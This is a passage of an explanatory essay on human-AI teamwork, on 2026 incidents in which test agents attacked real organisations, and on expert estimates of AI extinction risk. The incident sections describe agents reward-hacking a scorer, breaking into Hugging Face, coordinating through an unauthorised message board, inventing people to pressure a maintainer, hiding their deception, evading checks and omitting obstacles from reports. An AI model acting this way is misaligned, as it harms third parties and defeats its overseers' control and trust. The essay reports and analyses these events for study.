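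The comparison with horses also has weaknesses. Unlike horses, whose owners decided how many to breed, people can vote, tax whoever profits from the machines, and own land, homes and shares in companies, including AI companies. *On comparative advantage and AGI* uses horses to make a narrower point that holds despite these differences. People still keep some horses for pleasure, and may likewise keep paying other people for sport, entertainment and companionship. But no economic law guarantees enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one, or that they will pay a living wage. People might therefore need an income that doesn't come from work.

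Smith expects governments to step in before anyone starves, by taxing the owners of AI or limiting how much energy it uses. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies that this is no longer an economic argument, because it relies on society's willingness to keep people alive even if machines could make better use of the resources. That seems right, and Smith has moved some way towards this view. He now presents his essay as a case for some limit on data centres so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy people need, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

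Political protection is a good answer to the horse comparison as long as people control their governments and the machines belong to someone. One of Smith's remaining worries is that AI might come to own its means of production. People who fear a loss of control share this worry, and comparative advantage does not affect how likely it is.

### Does a person improve a stronger system?

People and machines can also work on the same task, rather than doing separate tasks and trading the results. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will keep some value as "verifiers of last resort", who check the work of AI agents because unchecked mistakes could be expensive. It describes this human advantage as provisional. Such a job is secure only if the checking improves the work.

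*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of them tested older kinds of AI rather than chatbots. The study distinguishes human augmentation, in which a human–AI team does better than the person alone, from human–AI synergy, in which the team does better than either the person or the AI alone.

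They measured the differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two partners by 0.23. When the person was better than the AI, the team beat the person working alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

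| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision, so the person had to judge when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also judge this well, while people who are bad at the task overrule the AI at the wrong times.

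The weaker partner could still have something to contribute. If the person's and the AI's mistakes on the hotel reviews were independent, at least one of them would be right about

1 − 0.45 × 0.27 = 88%

of the time. A team that always knew whom to believe would score 88%, far above the AI's 73%. The real mistakes were probably not independent, so the true ceiling may be lower. But the calculation shows how people can have useful knowledge that a machine lacks and still make its results worse.

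### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that surpass them. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which players could consult a computer during the game. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, describe eight "freestyle" tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, open to people, programs and teams of both, known as centaurs. Centaurs consistently took first place, although the best programs were already stronger than any human. The players attributed part of their success to knowing their program's weaknesses.

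Correspondence chess shows how much the advantage shrank as the programs improved. Players have days to think about each move and may use computers. Jon Edwards's *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. As recently as 2017 he could win by finding moves that the programs had missed, but programs based on neural networks have made this extremely difficult.

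The next championship ended in August 2025. Tani (2025) records in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 126 of the 136 games were draws. The other ten were wins only because one player, a former world champion, had died. Ten people now share the title, and the organisers could not find the usual 17 qualified players willing to enter the following final.

These draws mean that the best human players, with days to think, could no longer add enough to beat another person with a similar computer. The humans may still have contributed something. Perfect play in chess may well lead to a draw, so a player could improve on the computer's moves and still never win a game.

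Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulations to study how a team can decide which partner to trust, and how much chess expertise that takes. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, which learned entirely by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" program chose between their suggestions. The team played 1,000 games against a third program, scoring 1 for a win and half a point for a draw.

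When the partners were about equally strong, the average scores were:

| Who chose the moves | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with a chess expert as manager | 0.48–0.50 |
| Team with a manager trained on the partners' results | 0.54 |
| Team with an "oracle" that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The expert was another chess program. At its strongest setting it would have scored 0.94 playing alone, but it managed the team worse than a program that had learned which partner to rely on in which positions. So knowing the partners' strengths seems to be a separate skill from playing chess well.

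Shoresh and Loewenstein then made Leela stronger in steps and left Maia as it was. After the first step, the team still beat Leela alone. After each of the next two, neither the expert nor the trained manager could make the team better than Leela, though the oracle still could. Maia, though much weaker, still sometimes had the better move, but this happened rarely, and the expert and the trained manager could not tell when. The oracle's results overstate what any real team could achieve, because the oracle could see how the opponent would reply.

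### Teams with newer AI

The average results of human-AI teams have barely changed so far with language models, even though these can explain themselves and answer questions, unlike a chess program. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier work for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. By 26 October they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but where researchers had also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35.

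That second figure comes from only 171 of the comparisons, and the results varied greatly between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find and read the papers and checked only small samples by hand. Because they accept only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, many of the experiments probably used models weaker than those now on sale. Newer models seem unlikely to make people's contribution larger, if people add least when the machine is much stronger than they are.

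People can make a good system's results worse by trusting it too much or too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, and experienced radiologists were misled less often but still misled. In another study, recruiters who had a better AI read applications less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. People also tend to give too little weight to correct advice. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that people become less vigilant after seeing many accurate results, and may then fail to step in when the AI meets an unfamiliar case. This is a serious problem if human checks are meant to catch rare but dangerous mistakes.

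Dividing work between a person and an AI may be better than having the person review every answer. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had assigned each a separate part of the task in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. In the 2026 data, teams that divided the work did better, both against people alone and against the better partner. Researchers did not randomly choose which experiments divided the work, so something else about those experiments might explain the difference. Comparative advantage would still suggest this result, since each side does the part it is relatively better at.

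Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, think chess shows that the human role moves rather than vanishes. Once programs were strong enough, the success of a team of people and programs depended less on skill at chess and more on skill at choosing and adjusting the programs. When a machine is far better than a person at individual decisions, the person has many more chances to spoil those decisions than to improve them. They call such a person an "asymmetric error channel", but think the same person may still be valuable for setting objectives, handling exceptions and deciding how people use the system.

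The purpose of those tasks is to keep people in control, not to raise the average score. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may have to stay involved for legal, ethical or safety reasons even where the AI does better alone. But a company has a commercial reason to remove staff if it finds they make an AI's results worse. The experiments would support that decision, because they measure the errors people add to ordinary tasks and rarely include the kind of disaster a person might have stopped.

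## What AI systems have already done against their makers' intentions

Until recently, the threat debate was almost entirely about what AI systems might do. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that agents they were testing had attacked real computer systems or people. None of the testers had intended this. All three published accounts, and outside researchers examined the largest case.

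### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Each task in the test names a software flaw that the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give access to the flag. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

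OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released.

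According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Agents later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says its customers' data were not affected.

The agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they mistakenly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they got their flags. They had come to this conclusion after reading the research paper on ExploitGym. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed by handing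 in the flags they already had.

An early report by Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents might not have seen their work as cheating. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Wijk and colleagues later read the agents' chains of thought, the notes a model writes while working out what to do. In them, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task, and sometimes that it was unethical. One agent wrote that it should continue anyway because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

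A few agents refused to take part. Another asked the group whether it could email a real researcher for data, and dropped the idea when one agent objected that this would be manipulation. But in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

The investigation had important limits. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. The transcripts were far too long to read in full, so they relied on AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The assistants made several errors, and the investigators could not rule out that the assistants had misled them, so the motives of the agents behind the attack are less certain than its scale.

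### Anthropic's and AISI's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of these runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that provided the tests.

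The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run it recognised that the company was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious piece of software that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
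- An internal research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

The newest model behaved best, which Anthropic finds cautiously encouraging, though it acknowledges that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted the same cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort.

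That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of AISI's runs, compared with one run in 23,500 across all the models in Anthropic's review. The figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted only break-ins and included many different tests. But they suggest that how often a model misbehaves depends heavily on the situation, so no single rate describes how dangerous it is.

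### A drive of their own?

This behaviour has three main explanations. The agents may have had a drive of their own, such as a wish to survive or gain power. They may have pursued an assigned task and ignored everything else. Or they may have been continuing patterns from human writing, which includes many stories about hackers and rogue machines.

One of Boudry's readers sees the Hugging Face attack as self-preservation, because the agents stole credentials and tried to avoid detection. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 aimed for access to the scorer or information about it, and that this was the main motive for about 60. It also found that 66 were interested in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly. That does look like power-seeking, but access to more computers seems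 to have been mostly a way to reach the scorer or learn about it.

Agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, to learn something useful for the others. A drive for individual survival would have led them to avoid those experiments. Many of these agents thought the scorer would reject them because they had already seen the flag, so they had little left to lose. One judged its own utility to be "maybe already near zero". This is a simpler explanation for many of the sacrifices than loyalty to the group, like that of worker bees that die defending a hive, although loyalty is also possible, especially since nearly all the agents were copies of one model.

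Anthropic also saw no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own. The company was judging its own product, but its conclusion fits the independent findings at OpenAI.

### Pursuit of the task

Single-minded pursuit of a task explains more of what happened. AISI concludes that its agents were trying to solve the challenge and that the deception was a by-product. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for another way. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among the 198 that no model had ever solved.

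OpenAI's agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw, so they were pursuing a passing score rather than their assigned task. METR often finds this kind of reward hacking in its own tests, on a much smaller scale. Training may have encouraged the agents to do this. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this behaviour.

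Agents also helped others whose tasks were different from their own, which pursuing a score does not explain. Wijk and colleagues found that agents freely shared discoveries that did not benefit them, and rarely traded favours. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training that taught models to work in teams. Agents also adopted goals from one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

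The agents' aims changed within days, even though the agents had no lasting drives. This weakens the reassuring idea that a program's goal stays narrow and tied to its task.

### Role-play

Boudry prefers the explanation that language models imitate human writing. He thinks a model in use gains nothing from deceiving anyone, so he concludes that it can only appear to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares undying love only appears to love.

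The Hugging Face transcripts contain a lot of language that sounds like imitation. Agents swore, celebrated their breakthroughs and called their help to others altruistic. One was asked to accept "permadeath", a term from video games, and another did an "emotional check" before giving up the rest of its run. It is hard to see where this language could have come from except human writing.

Boudry has also described the models that interfered with a shutdown mechanism as playing a role, because their behaviour varied with the wording of their instructions. After the attack, OpenAI found something similar in a new test based on ExploitGym, where using the instructions and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence against a drive that persists in every setting. But it does not distinguish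 role-play from pursuit of a task, because a system trying to do its job should also respond to different instructions.

OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents increased during a training run. Imitation alone cannot explain the increase. Human writing may have supplied the agents' vocabulary and some of their ideas, but training with rewards probably made them more persistent and more likely to work together.

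The role-play objection is also more useful for understanding an AI system's motives than for judging its danger, because a system that is only playing a role can still do real harm. Boudry accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

He also reports that Séb Krier of Google criticises forecasters for assuming that AI capabilities "must arrive packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own". The forecasters, the AI Futures Project, reply that people talk about an AI's drives because this helps predict what it will do. The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both sides. The agents were not a unified entity, since they overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. But assuming that they were trying to pass the test predicts much of what they did, and they broke into Hugging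 Face despite not being unified.

### How far the testers' choices explain the events

All three organisations had switched off some of the usual safeguards in order to measure what the models could do at their most capable. Their tests differed in other ways:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
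| Could agents succeed as intended? | Often not | In two of the three incidents, they had trouble reaching the intended target | Yes, but faulty instructions sometimes made it seem impossible |
| Did agents know the targets were real? | Often | Sometimes, usually late | Unclear |
| How did the testers find out? | A security alert, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack | A later review of old runs | A security alert during the tests |

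Misconfiguration explains most of what happened at Anthropic. A model told it is in a simulation has some reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is a fair description of the research model, but less so of Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the company was real.

AISI's choices only partly explain why the agents misbehaved. It had left the internet open and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

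OpenAI staff missed several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but decided they did not need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

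OpenAI had also not used its chain-of-thought monitoring on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has had the chance to learn from the attack.

These decisions help explain why the agents could do damage, but they explain less about why so many agents went beyond their instructions once they had the opportunity. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

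### Harm that people direct

People have also used AI systems to do harm on purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for much of an espionage campaign. The group targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. The group told Claude that it was doing defensive work for a security company. As in Anthropic's own tests, the model attacked real targets because of a false belief about the situation, but this time people had planted that belief.

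The evidence on biological weapons is more reassuring, though limited. In a randomised trial in mid-2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. Some could use the AI models of the time, and others had only the internet. The models did not significantly help novices complete the core sequence of tasks, which was the main measure. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group succeeded.

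The trial could have missed a moderate benefit because there were so few successes in either group. The models have also improved greatly since then. But the result shows that a model's knowledge of biology does not automatically give a beginner practical laboratory skills.

The espionage campaign required skilled people to choose targets and direct the work, whereas nobody chose Hugging Face as a target. Safeguards against misuse are meant to detect people with bad intentions, so they may miss an agent that attacks someone during an ordinary assignment.

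### Which predictions held up

The Hugging Face attack supports the claim behind instrumental convergence, that a system with a mundane goal may seek access and resources without malice. It also weakens LeCun's reply to Russell that nobody would be stupid enough to build a dangerous machine without safeguards, because the testers had a sensible reason to switch safeguards off. They wanted to learn what the models could do before deciding how to protect the public from them.

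The attack is also relevant to the argument that human power comes from culture. One agent passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer then coordinated hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. People who worry about many AI systems sharing what they learn therefore have better evidence than those who worry about a lone machine genius.

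The agents' weaknesses didn't make them safe, either. In Anthropic's tests, the models got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. OpenAI's agents found new security flaws but failed to discover that they could already pass their test. This is an example of strange intelligence, and the foolish mistake helped cause the attack.

Little of the evidence suggests that present systems have a stable wish to dominate or survive. OpenAI's agents often tried to evade automatic checks but rarely seemed concerned with hiding from people, although AISI's agent did deceive people directly. Nobody was physically hurt. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, and Anthropic reports that none of its models tried to copy itself elsewhere. None of these incidents came close to a permanent loss of human control, but the investigation at OpenAI did not cover whether the agents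 would have done worse in other circumstances.

LeCun also expected people to correct machines that went wrong, but correction has been slower and less complete than he suggested. OpenAI has since begun rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. In late September, however, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra even though that model tended to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

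## How much fear is warranted now

The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents can do real damage without anyone intending it, but they provide little evidence of how likely a far larger disaster is. People who want a probability mostly turn to experts. They most often hear 10%, a figure given in answer to several quite different questions.

### What AI researchers estimate

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people to the 2023 survey. One question, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked, without setting a time limit, how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median of 1,321 answers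 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

The latest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, long before the July incidents. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. On the same question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

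The median doubled, but opinion probably didn't change dramatically, since the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 38% to 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, already gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. People like round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

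In 2023, 68% of survey respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined an invitation to take AI Impacts' survey in 2023. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

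This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried activists filled in the survey. It is a weaker answer to Dietterich, because someone who has barely considered extinction may write 5% to mean "unlikely". Wording does affect other answers in the survey. Respondents in the latest edition gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds almost the same, the date was 2098.

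*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the same question. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among people. The models were trained on human writing, probably including reports of these surveys, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

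### Why the estimates are hard to compare

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on BBC television. But Hinton's earlier estimate, according to New Humanist, was 10% within 30 years if governments do not regulate AI strongly.

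*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects two higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Setting these figures side by side shows how much they differ in what they measure:

| Source | Estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% (median) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | None |
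| Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | 10 years | None stated |
| Hinton, earlier estimate | 10% | Extinction | 30 years | No strong regulation |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Williams, as reported | 70% | Extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

The horizon alone makes a large difference. If the risk were the same every year, a probability P over n years would correspond to a yearly risk of

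1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

Hubinger's 10% over ten years is then about 1.05% a year, while Hinton's 10% over 30 years is about 0.35%. Williams's 70% over three years is about 33% a year, but it applies only if nobody regulates AI or slows it down, and quoting it without that condition would badly misreport him. If there were an even chance that someone did intervene, and intervening cut the three-year risk to 10%, the overall risk would be 40%.

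The feared outcomes also differ in severity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates recoverable disasters from irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction, and notes that a claim of permanence needs more evidence than a claim of severe harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts in several rounds, set a much lower bar. It counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, an amount a bad hurricane can reach. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. With realistic safeguards, only five did. NDTV's article on human extinction, *Will AI End Humanity?*, reported these estimates as a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm.

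The estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the survey question, three times the researchers' mean. Most people without an interest in the subject would not have gone. Irving made his estimate in a series of interviews with current and former laboratory staff. According to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the interview organisers admit their sample is unrepresentative. Another interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the risk at 10% or more and called that figure absurdly high.

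*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists risk estimates from well-known individuals, ranging from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These figures summarise how persuasive each person finds the arguments, and nobody can check them against past cases.

AI Impacts says its surveys show that some people who work in AI are worried and give reason to investigate the risk seriously, but are not reliable forecasts. That seems right. Better testing would be worth paying for whether the true risk is 2% or 20%, but whether governments should stop AI development altogether depends heavily on which figure is closer, and the surveys cannot establish that.

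### The dispute after Coxon's resignation

Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the main stage of model training. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". Two days later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

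In a poll of about 2,300 people dated 9 September, 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Blue Rose Research, which conducted the poll, has Democratic ties, and a technology think tank had earlier accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI.

Nate Soares wrote one of the essays that followed, urging people to act on the warning signs immediately. If he and Yudkowsky are right that companies cannot choose what their systems end up pursuing, then more capable systems make the problem worse, and the companies' good intentions do not help. The July incidents support the premise that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for, but they give much less support to his confidence that everyone would die as a result.

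Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reached a more moderate conclusion. On 12 September he called for companies and countries to cooperate in slowing AI development and to let in more outside observers. He also thought that within six to twelve months AI might be able to take over the entire internet. His warning carries some weight because his company profits from fast progress. But a leading company may also gain from rules that hold back its rivals, so his proposals should be judged on their merits.

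Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, disagreed about how soon the danger could arrive. "We are very far away," he told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity*. He would worry more about a virus escaping a laboratory and killing millions than about an AI doing so. His best evidence is that natural viruses have killed millions of people and AI systems have not. However, the two dangers overlap if AI helps someone make a virus. Broad and Metz also cite the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* put the risk of an existential catastrophe over a century at one in 30 from a pandemic and one in ten from AI.

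Two critics object to how the debate began rather than to its timing. Marx, a Canadian technology critic, compares the warnings to the plot of a science fiction film and doubts that the industry can be trusted to say where its technology is going. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that AI companies have set the terms of the discussion and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He says that calling a product dangerous is another way of calling it powerful. He also complains that journalists assumed the people building AI knew best and hardly asked where their claims came from.

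Warnings about AI can suit the industry and still be true. Ball is right that building a model does not make someone an expert on the fate of civilisation, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers of her own interview to be suspicious because a laboratory pays her. But Coxon insisted, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people tone it down for the press. Ball himself notes that Bostrom and Stephen Hawking gave such warnings years ago, and neither was selling AI. Marketing also does not explain why thousands of researchers, mostly outside the leading companies, give substantial odds of disaster when surveyed.

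Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, makes a version of this criticism that is harder to dismiss. He told Broad and Metz that many people who worry about AI "interpret all events in light of this story". Someone who believed in an AI takeover before modern AI existed may see the Hugging Face attack as the start of one, whatever the agents were trying to do. The best protection against this bias is to look closely at what each system did, and people who have long believed there is nothing to fear need to do the same.

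Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, thinks people should fear one another, and his main worry is that people will use AI to oppress and kill. He expects any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value it. This is his weakest argument, because intelligence does not by itself give an AI any particular goals. He adds that people would have many ways to fight back, including other AI systems.

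Many researchers share this order of priorities. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about false information, around 70% about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools and about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people, and 46% about a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

The remedies for these two fears sometimes conflict. Keeping the most capable models inside a few closely guarded companies would make them harder for criminals to use and easier to shut down. It would also give the people in charge of those companies, or a government that took them over, enormous power over everyone else. A plan to prevent an AI takeover therefore also needs some protection against a takeover by the people who control the AI.

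### Is it too early to be afraid?

Present systems are weak enough to turn off. Broad and Metz note that companies like OpenAI can shut down an AI that goes rogue, and that resistance to shutdown is so far a worry about future models. Someone could fairly conclude that fear is premature. Safeguards designed now may also be wrong for later systems, because nobody knows how those systems will work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that, over the longer term, AI will spread slowly, as past technologies did, and that people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

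The same fact can also lead to the opposite conclusion. If people can correct AI systems now but might not be able to later, now is the time to find their faults. Waiting for proof of danger could mean waiting until a disaster happens. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for starting work on new institutions early, so that governments need less time to catch up when important decisions arrive.

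A simple model shows when each side is right. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, c the cost of acting now, and C the cost of dealing with the danger later, if it is real. Let u be the chance that early action works. People who wait expect to pay pC. People who act now pay c for certain, and if their action fails they still face the later cost, so they expect to pay

c + p(1 − u)C.

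Acting now is cheaper if

c < u × p × C.

If there is a 10% chance of danger and early measures work half the time, early action is worthwhile only if C, the cost of dealing with the problem later, is more than 20 times the cost of acting early. Many software faults fall below that threshold, such as an annoying habit in a chatbot, which can wait for the next version. But once thousands of people have downloaded a model, correcting it may be impossible, in which case C is the damage the model goes on to do.

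Those who argue for calm therefore assume that a clear warning will come while mistakes can still be corrected without serious harm. The July incidents are mixed evidence for this. They were warnings that did limited damage, and the companies responded. But OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier and let the tests continue, and an off switch protects people only if someone recognises in time that they should use it.

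Predictions that a technology is far off have a poor record too. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that about two months before the Wright brothers flew, the New York Times predicted that powered flight was a million years away. This is only one example, and people have also predicted plenty of inventions that never came, but it shows that confidence about a distant date is unreliable.

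AI's early stage is a good reason to be calm about today's chatbots, but it doesn't justify delaying regulation. If a law takes three years to draft, pass and enforce, lawmakers who wait for a dangerous system will regulate it three years late. AI is improving so quickly that they have to write rules for systems they haven't seen.

### The precautionary principle

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that AI systems may soon evolve beyond human control. In their reply to Boudry, they argued that serious experts share similar intuitions about catastrophic harm and concluded that the precautionary principle should apply. Countries adopted this principle for environmental protection in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens.

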